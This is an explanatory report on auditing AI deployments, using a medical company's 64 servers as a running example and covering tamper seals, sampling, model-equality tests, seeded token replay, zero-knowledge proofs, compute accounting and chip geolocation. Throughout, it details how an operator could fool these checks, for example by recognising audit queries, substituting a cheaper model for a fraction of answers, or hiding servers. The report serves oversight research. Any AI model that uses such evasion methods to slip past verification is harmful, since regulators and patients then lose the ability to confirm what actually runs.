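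The argument depends on the operator's resources. Ordinary companies mostly look for weaknesses in software, which signed firmware and secure boot can address. Well-funded groups outside government can also carry out some physical attacks. For both, protection is good enough if defeating it costs more than obeying the rules. States have laboratories that can edit individual chips, so protection against them can't be perfect, but editing thousands of chips one by one would be too expensive to be plausible. Inspectors could look for traces of tampering by cutting open sample chips or finding inconsistencies in a register. Ansari considers a compromised supply chain the greater danger from states, since one change at the factory could affect an entire production run.

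I find the general argument persuasive, but two of its assumptions seem too optimistic for the medical audit. TEE.fail made a physical attack feasible for hobbyists, so the auditor can't assume that a commercial operator will limit itself to software. The company also has only 64 servers, and an attack that is too laborious for thousands of chips may be manageable for five.

Tamper evidence also has to last until someone checks for it. A copied key leaves no trace in later reports, and the company could remove its tampering equipment long before an inspection. A seal on the case helps because even a few minutes of tampering leaves a lasting mark on it. Attestation detects many of the software changes that leave a seal intact, so the two work best together. Software flaws in the chip remain a problem for both.

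The auditor would have to supply the seals, record their numbers and photograph them, since a company that bought its own could replace a broken one. When a server's memory module fails, the company could take the server out of service and wait for an inspector, or open it and accept a new inspection and reset before using it to treat patients again. With 64 servers, either rule seems workable. A state might be able to copy the seals, in which case the auditor would need several kinds of seal, or monitoring devices outside the chips.

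Stronger enclosures would react to an intrusion. Ansari describes a proposed design called FlexHEG, which places a separate processor in a sealed casing with the AI chip to supervise it. If someone broke in, the device would erase its secrets, leaving no key to copy, and could permanently disable itself by blowing tiny fuses. Its designers believe some version is feasible, but they say high physical security could take several years and early versions may have to compromise.

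### How many servers to inspect

Seals are useful only if someone examines them. Ansari rates physical inspection as possible with current methods, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. The auditor will therefore usually check a sample, and should choose it at random after arriving.

Suppose the company has altered 5 of its 64 servers and an inspector examines 10. The chance that all 10 are sound is

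(59/64) × (58/63) × … × (50/55) ≈ 0.41.

So the inspector misses all five altered servers about 41% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the inspector has to examine 28. The number depends heavily on how many servers the company has altered:

| Altered servers | Chance that 10 checks miss them all | Checks needed for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 61 |
| 2 | 71% | 50 |
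| 5 | 41% | 28 |
| 10 | 16% | 16 |
| 20 | 2% | 8 |

Sampling is thus fairly good at catching a company that serves a cheaper model to a large share of its patients, because the company would probably need to alter many servers, but it is poor at finding a single server that runs an unsafe copy for one client. For a deployment of this size, the regulator might as well have all 64 servers examined. Sampling makes more sense for an operator with thousands of servers.

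These figures assume that an inspector who examines an altered server always notices the alteration. If the inspector notices only half the time, 28 checks give about a 71% chance of detection instead of 95%, and even checking all 64 servers gives only 97%. Better seals and better-trained inspectors may therefore help more than extra checks. The highest level of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing* goes further and includes destroying samples of the hardware to test them.

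Repeated visits also help. Four visits with 10 random checks each would miss five altered servers only about 3% of the time, if the company left them in place throughout. That takes 40 checks, more than the 28 needed on a single visit, but the company can't assume it is safe once the inspector has left.

Inspectors have to visit unannounced if the servers have no seals. With a week's notice, the operator could remove its equipment and reload the approved software, and even an hour's delay at the gate might be enough. Seals make notice less of a problem, because the operator can't easily restore a broken one. In either case, inspectors need a legal right to enter, because an operator that has already broken the seals may well refuse the visit.

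## Checking the answers instead of the machine

The auditor can use seals and signed reports to check the medical company's equipment. The auditor can also check the equipment's answers, and a stolen attestation key wouldn't help the company pass that check. The answers provide direct evidence about whether patients are served by the approved software or by a cheaper model behind the router, which a truthful report from server 12 can leave open.

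How much the auditor can learn depends on its access. With only a customer account, it can look for statistical differences between the service and a trusted copy of the model. With the weights, it can recompute individual answers. If the weights are secret, it needs the company to prove where an answer came from.

### Testing the service as a customer

A language model chooses each token partly at random, so it can answer the same question in different ways. One odd answer proves little, and the auditor has to compare many. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, send the same prompts to the service and to a trusted source, such as a copy of the model on their own machine. They then compute

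*D* = E[*k*(*a*, *a*′)] + E[*k*(*b*, *b*′)] − 2E[*k*(*a*, *b*)].

Here *a* and *a*′ are two trusted answers to one prompt, *b* and *b*′ are two answers from the service, *k* counts the positions at which two answers have the same token, and E is the average over such pairs. Suppose two trusted answers match at 12 positions on average, two service answers at 14, and a trusted answer and a service answer at 10. Then *D* = 12 + 14 − 20 = 6. If one model had written all the answers, the three averages would be about equal and *D* would be close to zero. To see how large *D* can get by chance, the auditor computes it for many pairs of samples drawn only from the trusted copy.

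With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked models (power is the chance of detecting a change that is really there). Many services return plain text instead of tokens, which makes detection harder. These are the results for plain text when the service was supposed to run Llama-3.1 8B:

| What ran instead | Chance of detection |
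|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini or OLMo 7B, from other developers | 100% |
| Llama-3 8B, the previous version | 76% |
| Llama-3.1 70B, a larger model from the same family | 75% |
| The right model, compressed to 4 bits | 100% |
| The right model, with a watermark in its text | 32% |
| The right model, compressed to 8 bits | 7% |

The researchers accepted a 5% rate of false alarms, so 7% is hardly better than chance.

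In the summer of 2024, they also tested 31 commercial services, run by nine companies, that offered four Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's version as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than $1. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies whose services passed every test. A failed test shows that the answers differ but does not show why. The cause could be compression, a watermark or a mistake in the settings.

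### Questions that don't look like an audit

These services had no reason to expect a test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines how a dishonest provider could pass one. Compressing a model to 8 bits was enough to defeat some methods. When the researchers trained classifiers to distinguish four models' writing from that of their 8-bit copies, accuracy was between 49% and 52%, although similar classifiers can tell unrelated models apart about 98% of the time. Asking a model for its name is also unreliable, because a provider can use the system prompt to make it give a different one.

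A provider can also evade detection by sending most questions to the right model and only some to a cheap one, because the answers as a whole then look nearly normal. The equality test lost almost all its power once the share of substituted answers fell to 20%.

A provider can also try to recognise the auditor by comparing each incoming question with published benchmarks, then send any match to the genuine model and everything else to the cheap one. Repeated prompts can reveal the auditor too. The equality test is vulnerable to this because it sends fragments of Wikipedia about ten times each, which no patient would do. The medical company's auditor should therefore use ordinary accounts, ask realistic questions at ordinary hours and avoid repeating them.

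*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, needs only one answer to each question, which makes the test easier to hide. It also deals with the risk of falsely accusing honest providers, who choose their own temperature (a setting that controls how random the answers are), repetition penalties and system prompts. A test that compares a service with one exact configuration may mistake these differences for substitution. But when the researchers recalibrated the equality test and another earlier method to tolerate such differences, neither could detect 10% substitution with 200 requests.

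Their own test requires the claimed model's weights, and it works like this:

1. The auditor collects one answer to each of 200 questions.
2. It runs the answers through its own copy of the model and measures how surprising each one is, compared with what the model would normally write.
3. It adjusts the temperature in this calculation until the answers are, on average, as surprising as they should be. This absorbs most of the effect of the provider's settings, which shift all the answers together.
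4. It counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising. If there are more than honest configurations would produce, it flags the service.

The method caught 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and test setting, and the median was 99%. An audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took a few minutes on a GPU. The method failed completely in one case, even with 400 requests, when an older Qwen model served from the developer's own platform replaced the newer one under ordinary user settings. With 200 requests, it detected the same older model from another provider 69% of the time, so an auditor can't assume that a method that catches a substitute from one provider will catch it from every provider.

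Across 26 honest services, the highest rate of false alarms was 6.9%. That is low enough for choosing whom to investigate, but a regulator shouldn't withdraw a licence over a single flag, because up to one in 14 audits of an honest service might produce a false alarm.

When a model's weights are secret, an auditor can check a reseller by comparing its answers with those of the developer's official service. *KBF* (2026) does this by probing the edge of what a model knows. It detected all 155 substitutions in its main test and wrongly rejected none of 16 genuine services, at about $0.67 per audit for GPT-6 Astra. Other tests, including *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) and *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), estimate how much of the traffic goes to a different model. All of these tests need a trustworthy reference. If the party under audit also runs the official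 service, a comparison with that service can't show whether the party is running the approved version.

### Why two honest machines can disagree

The medical model's weights are public, so besides comparing statistics, the auditor can rerun a patient's question on its own machine and check whether it gets the same answer. But two machines running the same unaltered model often give different answers, even with identical software and settings.

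The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in 16-bit arithmetic with the numbers 65,504, −65,504 and 1. Adding the first two gives 0, and then adding 1 gives 1. But if the computer starts with −65,504 + 1, the exact result of −65,503 doesn't fit the format and rounds back to −65,504, so adding 65,504 gives 0.

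A model adds up enormous quantities of numbers, and the order, which can slightly change the result, depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. The researchers found a short multiplication that gives 0 on one Nvidia GPU, the L40S, and 0.0020 on another, the A100. Such differences are usually harmless, but occasionally two tokens are almost equally likely and a tiny change decides which one the model picks. Every later token depends on that choice, so the rest of the answer can be completely different. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one prompt, run 1,000 times on the same software with the model always taking the most likely token, produced 80 different answers.

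One response is to remove the variation. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that controls every source of it, so that an honest rerun matches the original bit for bit and a simple comparison settles any dispute. But the operator has to build its service this way, and Badash and colleagues warn that disabling the hardware's variable features often slows it down a lot.

Hawkeye reproduces the GPUs' arithmetic on the auditor's computer, without changing the operator's GPUs. Nvidia doesn't publish exactly how its chips add and round, so the researchers ran tests with carefully chosen numbers to find the order of addition, when the chips round, and how much precision they keep in between. They then wrote a simulator that runs on an ordinary processor. It reproduced multiplications of 4,096 × 4,096 matrices exactly, in every trial, for three generations of GPU and three number formats.

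The auditor has to know which type of GPU did the work, which is another reason for the regulator's record to name it. The three generations don't include the newer Blackwell. Hawkeye also reproduces only what happens inside the chip, so the auditor would have to copy how the software divides a large calculation into pieces, including the effect of other patients' requests in the same batch. Ordinary processors are far slower than GPUs at this work, so exact reproduction is probably best kept for a few disputed answers.

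### Comparing tokens under a shared random seed

Karvonen and colleagues accept that the numbers will differ slightly and measure whether the difference is small enough to be rounding. Their method relies on the way that most serving software makes random choices. For each possible next token *i*, the model produces a score ℓ*ᵢ*. The software adds random noise *gᵢ*, multiplied by the temperature *T*, and picks the token with the highest total:

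*t* = argmax(ℓ*ᵢ* + *T* · *gᵢ*).

The noise comes from a random seed, a starting number that determines all the "random" values after it. If the auditor knows the seed, it can generate the same noise, and the choice of token is no longer random from its point of view. A check of one answer goes as follows:

1. The auditor sends a question and specifies the seed.
2. The company returns an answer.
3. The auditor feeds the question and the whole answer into its own copy of the model, which gives the scores at every position in one pass.
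4. At each position, the auditor adds the noise and finds the token that its own copy would have picked.
5. If the company's token is different, the auditor records the gap between the two totals.

Suppose the auditor's copy gives "daily" a total of 7.31 and "twice" a total of 7.29, and the company's answer has "twice". The gap is 0.02, which rounding could easily cause. If the company's answer had "weekly", with a total of 4.1, the gap would be about 3.2, which a machine running the model as claimed would very rarely produce. One mismatch doesn't affect the rest of the comparison, because the auditor always continues from the company's own text. Step 3 is also quick, since a model can read an existing answer three to five times as fast as it can write one.

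More than 98% of tokens agreed exactly between honest machines. To measure detection, the researchers used the AUC, which is the chance that a batch of tokens from an altered system looks worse than a batch from an honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. These are the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of their three models:

| What the operator changed | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
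|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the wrong seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Compressed the weights to 4 bits | 0.978 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Stored the model's working memory of the conversation in 8 bits | 0.832 | 0.922 | 0.979 | 1.000 |
| Raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.624 | 0.769 |

About 300 tokens, or a couple of paragraphs, are nearly enough to detect 4-bit compression. The AUC slightly overstates how well the test works for an auditor who must avoid false accusations. If only false-alarm rates below 1% count, the AUC for 300 tokens falls from 0.999 to 0.977. The small temperature change was hard to detect partly because the researchers allowed for several kinds of hardware that an honest operator might use. When the auditor used the same type of GPU and the same software as the operator, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it.

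The shared seed also prevents a simple way to cheat. Without it, an auditor might check how likely the answers are on average, and a company that compressed the model could adjust the temperature until that average came out right. In the experiments, this adjustment reduced detection almost to chance, but it no longer worked when the seed was fixed and the auditor checked individual tokens.

In November 2025, the researchers tried their method on five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B. They set the temperature to zero, which removes random noise, so the services didn't need to accept a seed. Groq's answers were close to the uncompressed model's, and SiliconFlow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. At least two of those three used an older template for formatting conversations, with an older system prompt, which probably explains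 much of the difference. The medical regulator would avoid this ambiguity by specifying the template and system prompt in its record of the approved software.

Tests at temperature zero are easy to recognise, however, so a dishonest company could run the approved model for those requests and a cheaper one for everybody else. To check ordinary traffic, the auditor needs the company to accept seeds and disclose its code for choosing tokens. The regulator could make both a condition of approval. Many services also use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the main model checks them. The researchers sketch how to extend their method to speculative decoding but haven't tested it.

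Another version compares the model's internal values, which the company compresses into a short fingerprint and sends with the answer. This version needs no shared seed and can detect 4-bit compression from two tokens with an AUC above 0.999. But the fingerprint shows only that the right model processed the text, and the company could have produced the text some other way first. Doing so would save no money, because the company would still have to run the full model, so the method works well against cost-cutting. But a company that wanted to give patients unapproved answers might think the extra computing worth paying for.

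### When the weights are secret

If the medical company had licensed a model with secret weights, the auditor could not rerun it. The developer could publish a commitment to the weights, and the company could supply a zero-knowledge proof that those weights produced a given answer. The auditor could confirm this from the proof without learning anything else about the weights.

The obstacle has been how long the proofs take. Karvonen and colleagues cite zkLLM, a 2024 system that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Writing an answer takes one pass per token, so proving a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days. zkLLM and similar systems also prove a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, which differs slightly from the version that served the patient.

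*IMMACULATE* reduces the cost by proving only a few answers, and it leaves the service's normal arithmetic alone:

1. The owner of the model publishes a commitment to its full-precision weights.
2. As the server writes each answer, it records the scores behind every choice and commits to them.
3. The auditor sends questions as an ordinary user and asks for proofs only after the answers have arrived.
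4. For those answers, the server proves how far its recorded scores were from the ones the full-precision model would have given, assuming the same choices at every step.
5. The auditor looks at these distances over many answers. Rounding keeps them small and stable, a different model makes them much larger, and stronger compression spreads them out.

The prototype slowed the service by about 1%. It can also detect when a provider charges for hidden reasoning that never took place, which customers could not tell from the visible answer.

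The low cost depends on the operator cheating to save money, and doing so on at least 10% of queries. The method also assumes that the operator can't tell which queries come from the auditor and won't use extra computing power to serve a different model. A company that has removed a safeguard might well pay for that computing power to keep the removal secret.

### How many answers to check

The same calculation applies whether the auditor reruns answers or asks for proofs. Let *p* be the share of answers that the company alters and *d* the chance that a check recognises an altered answer. Each random check then catches the company with probability *pd* and misses it with probability 1 − *pd*. After *N* independent checks, the chance of having missed every time is (1 − *pd*)^*N*. If the auditor will accept a chance *m* of missing the cheating altogether, it needs

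*N* = ln(*m*) / ln(1 − *pd*).

For a 5% chance of missing it, the formula gives:

| Share of answers altered | Chance of recognising an altered answer | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 29 |
| 10% | 50% | 59 |
| 10% | 1% | About 3,000 |
| 1% | 100% | 299 |
| 1% | 1% | About 30,000 |
| 0.01% | 100% | About 30,000 |

The formula doesn't include population size, so a service with a billion users needs no more checks than one with a million. *IMMACULATE* uses the third row to argue that even a very weak test is practical, since 3,000 queries are negligible for a large provider.

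That argument depends on the test having no false alarms. If the test wrongly flags one honest answer in 1,000, an honest company would have about a 95% chance of at least one false alarm over 3,000 checks, so a single alarm would be almost worthless as evidence. The auditor would have to compare the number of alarms with the number expected from an honest service, which takes more checks.

If the company recognises nine out of ten audit questions and answers those honestly, *d* falls from 100% to 10%. If 10% of answers are altered, the auditor then needs 299 checks under the formula instead of 29.

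### Replaying part of a calculation

Proofs take less computation if the auditor checks only part of each answer's calculation. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called AFTUNE that does this for both fine-tuning and answering questions. A model processes text through a series of layers, each working on the previous layer's output. AFTUNE divides the layers into blocks. The operator stores the values that pass between blocks and immediately sends the customer their hashes, so it can't change the values later without detection.

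Later, the customer picks a block at random. A protected processor at the operator's site loads that block's weights and stored input and checks them against the hashes. It then recomputes the output and compares it with the stored output, allowing for rounding. The weights never leave the site. If every block is correct, and each block's output is the next one's input, the whole calculation is correct.

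Suppose the medical model has 80 layers divided into eight blocks, and the company skips one block's calculations in every answer. Checking one random block per answer would catch this one time in eight. By the sampling formula, checking 23 answers would give a 95% chance of catching it at least once. Swapping the whole model should be easier to catch, because the calculations would be wrong in every block.

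Because the blocks are small, AFTUNE can check them in the protected area of an ordinary processor, which couldn't hold an entire large model. The operator's GPUs can run at close to full speed because the checking happens afterwards. But the method still relies on a TEE at the operator's site, and Jin and colleagues leave attacks on TEEs out of scope. The regulator could have a neutral party hold the checking processor, as long as the developer agreed to send its weights there.

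### A proof that needs no trusted chip

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a system for secret models that doesn't require the auditor to trust any hardware or see the weights. Before the service opens, the provider publishes a commitment to its weights, number formats, hidden prompts and rule for choosing tokens. The serving software then runs normally, with added code that records intermediate results. After each answer, a separate program commits to this record and proves that randomly selected pieces of the calculation are correct within the limits of rounding. Anybody with an ordinary computer can check the proof.

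The commitment includes the hidden prompts, so the medical company couldn't replace the system prompt unnoticed. It would need a separate commitment for its safety filter, because the current version doesn't cover the output of other models.

At the default settings, a company could skip just under half of the computation in every answer, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Song reasons that the usual ways of saving money affect much more of the computation. Sending a question to a cheaper model makes nearly all of the calculation wrong, and so does compressing all the weights, once the system counts the later steps that depend on them.

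The number of samples follows from that threshold. If half of the pieces are bad, one random sample misses them with probability 1/2, and 105 samples all miss with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Song also allows for a company that secretly makes up to 2⁶⁴ attempts and submits the luckiest, which raises its chance of success to at most 2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹. The system takes 105 samples from each of three groups, which cover reading the input, generating the answer and choosing the tokens. Stricter thresholds require more:

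| Bad share the system tolerates | Samples | Proving cost compared with the default |
|---|---|---|
| Just under 50% | 315 | 1 |
| Just under 30% | 615 | 1.95 times |
| Just under 20% | 981 | 3.1 times |
| Just under 10% | 2,073 | 6.6 times |

Even the strictest of these leaves a lot of room for harmful changes to medical advice. Changing "5 mg" to "50 mg" may alter only one token in an answer of several hundred. Song states that the system doesn't guarantee to catch small changes to the output by a provider that has done the full computation. It protects against paying for one model and getting another, but a regulator worried about dangerous answers would need something else as well.

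Proving is still slow, although it has become much faster. A full proof with 315 samples took about 65 minutes for one answer from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, on a consumer graphics card. A newer version took 9.5 minutes on a more powerful card, about 103 times as long as generating the answer. It needs only 153 samples because the auditor chooses the random seed after the company has committed to its record, which gives the company far less opportunity to retry. An ordinary processor checked the finished proof in 11 seconds.

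A proof for Qwen3-4B, which has about seven times as many parameters, took 273 seconds with only six samples. This shows that the software can handle the model but gives little indication of the resources a full proof would need. For a model with 30 billion parameters, Song has proved individual calculations without connecting them to an answer a user received.

In a test of deliberate cheating on the smallest model, the system accepted an honest answer and rejected all 13 dishonest ones, including answers with 4-bit weights, skipped layers or an altered hidden prompt. It also raised no false alarms in 1.85 million pieces of matrix calculation from five models. Honest operators still have to configure their software carefully. A common default setting makes PyTorch, a widely used AI library, round more coarsely than the system allows, so an honest company that left it on could fail the check.

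At these speeds, proving every answer is impractical. Song suggests proving about 1%, which would still take roughly as much computing as the service itself. Proving 29 random answers from the smallest model would take an auditor about four and a half hours on one card, and proving 299 would take about two days. A useful medical model would probably be far larger. If the weights are public, or the auditor can see them in confidence, rerunning the answers takes much less computing than proving them and can detect smaller deviations.

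### What correct answers leave open

If the auditor reruns 299 of its own questions and every answer is right, it can be fairly confident that the company alters less than 1% of the answers to questions like those. But the company could use the 64 servers' spare capacity at night for a private client, and that work would not pass through the service that patients use. Reruns could expose it only if the auditor had a record of everything the machines did, and getting that record is part of the larger task of accounting for a whole data centre.

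Rare deviations are also hard to find. If the company alters one answer in 10,000 and handles 100,000 questions a day, ten patients a day get an altered answer. Catching this takes about 30,000 checks. That may be practical with reruns, since each takes a single pass through the model, but generating that many zero-knowledge proofs at 570 seconds each would keep one card busy for more than six months.

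Asking more questions doesn't help if the company alters answers only for certain users or questions. It might switch off the safety filter only for one clinic's accounts, or only when a question contains a certain phrase. An auditor who never uses those accounts or that phrase won't see the altered answers.

A better check would use real exchanges, chosen afterwards. Hospitals could keep each question, answer and seed, and the auditor could pick from these records at random and rerun them. The company would have had to answer before anyone knew which exchanges the auditor would pick, so it couldn't behave well only on those. This would require a way to protect patients' privacy, and one clinic's records might still be too small a part of the total to be picked often. The method also depends on users' cooperation, and a private client who asked for the model without its safeguards would have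 good reason to withhold its records.

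## Finding machines and work that were not declared

Even if every check on the medical company's 64 servers succeeds, the auditor won't know whether there is a 65th server in another building, or whether the 64 did extra work at night for a private client. The auditor therefore has to account for everything the declared machines did and also look for undeclared hardware.

### Four things to confirm

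Baker and colleagues divide the whole problem into four parts. For the medical company, the auditor would have to confirm that:

1. the 64 servers really did the work that the company declared;
2. that work followed the rules, for example by using the approved version;
3. the 64 servers did no other work of any significant size;
4. the company has no other machines that it could use to break the rules.

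A company that wants to cheat will choose the method the auditor is least likely to detect. Suppose the auditor would catch a false report about a declared server 99% of the time, but a hidden server only 10% of the time. The company will then use a hidden server, and the whole audit has about a 10% chance of catching it. The company could also split the forbidden work between spare capacity and hidden machines, so that neither part is large enough to notice. To allow for this, Baker and colleagues suggest that each search should look for violations half the size of the smallest one that matters.

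They describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four parts. If one layer fails, another may still catch the violation. This is how they judged the layers in July 2025:

| Layer | How it would work | How ready it was |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips sign records of their own work | Some versions are common, but probably not robust enough |
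| Network taps | Separate devices record data passing between machines | Not ready. The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Meters measure the chips' activity, and trusted machines rerun samples of the declared work | Not ready, though they could be fitted to existing chips |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Ready to use, but of unclear effectiveness |
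| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Simple and well established, but staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Spy agencies look for violations | Already in use, but hard for third parties to check |

The paper concludes that an operator could probably evade all three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Better security features might also require replacing the chips, which would cost $120 billion for 4 million H100s at $30,000 each. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, still considered the technical tools unready in December 2026. A treaty to pause AI training at that point would probably have meant shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites.

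### Watching the machines from outside

A separate monitoring device can be much simpler than an AI chip that also reports on its own work. The device can come from a supplier the auditor trusts, and the auditor can attach it to servers the company already owns.

A network tap is a device that copies data passing along a cable. Baker and colleagues describe taps that would log a random sample of the traffic between racks, servers or individual accelerators. The auditor would compare this sample with the traffic that the declared work should have produced. If the taps indicated that server 12 sent out 50,000 answers in a night and the company had declared 30,000, the company would have to explain the other 20,000. A tap on the router could also reveal that patients' questions were going to another firm's model.

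The traffic between the eight accelerators inside a server would be more revealing, but it is harder to reach. It passes through proprietary parts, some of them packaged together with the chips, and manufacturers would have to redesign or modify these parts before anyone could tap all of it. The traffic may also be encrypted. If only the attested virtual machine can read a patient's question, a tap outside it records unreadable data unless someone shares the key. The auditor could still count the messages and measure their length.

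Analog sensors measure physical quantities such as power draw, temperature or electromagnetic emissions. The auditor could fit one to every accelerator, or one to every rack if it can accept a larger measurement error. A power meter is simple and doesn't interfere with the server's work. It can show when a server was busy, but not which model it was running.

The operator may worry that the auditor's devices contain hidden functions for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides agree on a simple, published design, and that the operator take apart a random sample of the devices. The devices would have no internet connection, and inspectors would read them on site, accompanied by the operator's staff, as nuclear inspectors do. The auditor would keep the devices in tamper-evident cases because the operator might interfere with them.

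The auditor also needs somewhere to analyse sensitive records, such as secret weights or patients' questions. The proposed solution is a trusted cluster, a small group of machines that the auditor supplies, guards and runs. The operator would control what leaves the building, and could search people at the door and line the room with metal to block radio signals, so that little more than a "pass" or "fail" gets out. The cluster would rerun random samples of the declared work and compare the results, using methods such as the token comparison described earlier.

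Using the company's type of chip in the cluster makes the results easier to compare, but a state that controlled the manufacturer could have put the same back door in both sets of chips. The auditor could instead ask the company to convert its code for a different chip. Another option is to simulate the original chip in software, but one expert told Baker and colleagues that this takes about 10,000 times as much computing, so it would suit only tiny samples.

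### Adding up the declared work

The reruns show that the declared work is real, but the accelerators may have done other work as well. Compute accounting is meant to detect this by comparing the total declared work with the time that the accelerators were active:

1. The company declares all its work, and the trusted cluster reruns random samples.
2. The auditor calculates how many arithmetic operations the declared work required.
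3. The auditor converts this into chip-hours (one accelerator working for one hour), using an estimate of how efficiently the accelerators can do such work.
4. Power meters show how many chip-hours the accelerators were actually active.
5. The company has to explain any large difference.

The conversion in step 3 is

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation),

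where utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that the work achieves. Suppose that each of the 512 accelerators has a peak of 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, and the auditor assumes 40% utilisation. In one day, the meters record 512 × 24 = 12,288 active chip-hours. The declared answers required 1.63 × 10²² operations, so they account for

1.63 × 10²² / (3.6 × 10¹⁸ × 0.40) ≈ 11,300 chip-hours.

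About 8% of the active time is unexplained. Across 512 accelerators, that is equivalent to 41 accelerators, or five whole servers, working all day on something the company didn't declare. But if the auditor's method has an error of 8%, the company may have declared all its work. The same error could also hide 41 accelerators' worth of undeclared work.

Most of the error is likely to come from the utilisation figure, which can be anything from below 1% to around 90% depending on the work, the hardware and the programming. Suppose the auditor assumes 40%, but the company's engineers have reached 43.5% without telling the auditor. The company can then do the work expected of 512 accelerators on 471 and use the other 41 for the private client, and the accounts will balance. If the auditor assumes 43.5% instead, an honest company that achieves only 40% will appear to be hiding 41 accelerators.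 Baker and colleagues suggest giving honest operators technical help to reach the assumed efficiency. A medical service may find that efficiency difficult to reach, because it might have to leave some capacity unused to answer patients quickly.

To detect one extra server's worth of work on the declared machines, the auditor would need an error below 1.6%, because a server's 8 accelerators are about 1.6% of the 512 declared. That would be difficult, since training speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day when Meta trained its Llama 3 models. The problem also grows with the size of the site. An 8% error at a site with 100,000 accelerators would hide the work of 8,000.

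Another approach is to estimate the total operations from the power meters:

operations = ∫ *P*(*t*) · *e*(*t*) d*t*,

where *P* is the power draw in watts at time *t* and *e* is the number of operations the chip performs per joule of energy. The difficulty is that *e* depends on the number format, the amount of data moving to and from memory, the temperature and even the wear on the chip. In training, chips also repeat some calculations to avoid fetching stored results, so the auditor has to allow for operations that add nothing to the declared total. Ordinary question-answering involves little of this repetition, so the method is easier to apply to the medical company.

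The trusted cluster could also run the declared work and record how its power draw rises and falls, and the auditor would look for the same pattern in the company's meter readings. If the engineers had found a faster method and kept it secret, the pattern might change. Baker and colleagues leave open whether an operator could fit its work into fewer hours and still imitate the expected pattern.

The company might also inflate its declared work by listing the same job twice or submitting code padded with pointless calculations that it never ran. The auditor can look for duplicates and inspect the code, though padded code is hard to detect, according to the paper. Inspectors should also look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators, because the accounting covers only metered electricity.

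### Tracing the chips

Compute accounting can't detect the 65th server because it has no meter. Sales records from the companies that sell accelerators are a better place to start. If they show that the medical company bought 520 accelerators and it has declared 512, the auditor can ask where the other eight are. Baker and colleagues propose checking the location and owner of a random sample of chips, from manufacture to destruction. Users with only a few chips might be exempt, which would be a serious gap in the medical case because eight accelerators are enough for the private client.

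Sales records also miss chips that the company bought second-hand, smuggled in or rented. A company can rent a server from a cloud provider without buying any hardware, so the auditor should examine its invoices and bank payments as well. Building plans could reveal a hidden room, and satellite images could reveal a large data centre but not a single server in an office. The paper treats all of these checks as supplementary because an operator could evade each of them.

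Export controls show how hard it is to keep track of chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 of these chips into China in 2024 and 2025. In September 2026, C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that restricted NVIDIA chips were still reaching China through routes that included university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia.

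American officials visit foreign buyers to check that exported goods are where they should be. Diaz Trade Law's *BIS End-Use Checks* explains that a buyer can lose access to easier export rules because officials couldn't complete a visit, even if they found no wrongdoing. If the buyer's government is still blocking the visit 60 days after the buyer goes on a warning list, the US begins proceedings that can lead to much tighter restrictions. This gives both the buyer and its government a reason to cooperate.

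On-site inspections take a lot of staff. A video tour is cheaper, but *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, warns that the buyer could stage the tour or generate the video with AI. IAPS suggests routine remote checks of each chip's location, followed by a video or on-site inspection if something looks wrong.

### Working out where a chip is

The leading method for remote checks measures how long a chip takes to reply:

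1. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a nonce.
2. The chip signs the nonce with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and notes how long the round trip took.

A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds going each way, so the key that signed the reply must be within 1,000 km of the server. In general,

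maximum distance = ½ × round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond.

A slow connection and the time the chip spends signing both make the chip look farther away. If signing takes 2 milliseconds, the upper limit on the chip's distance grows by 200 km. The operator can add delay but can't make the signal travel faster than light in the cable, so it can't use delay to make a distant chip look near. A slow reply is weak evidence of where the chip is, because the chip may be far away or the connection may be poor.

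Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that regulators don't use GPS because its signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake. Measuring signal delay is less precise, but it can be enough to establish that a chip sold to Malaysia isn't in China.

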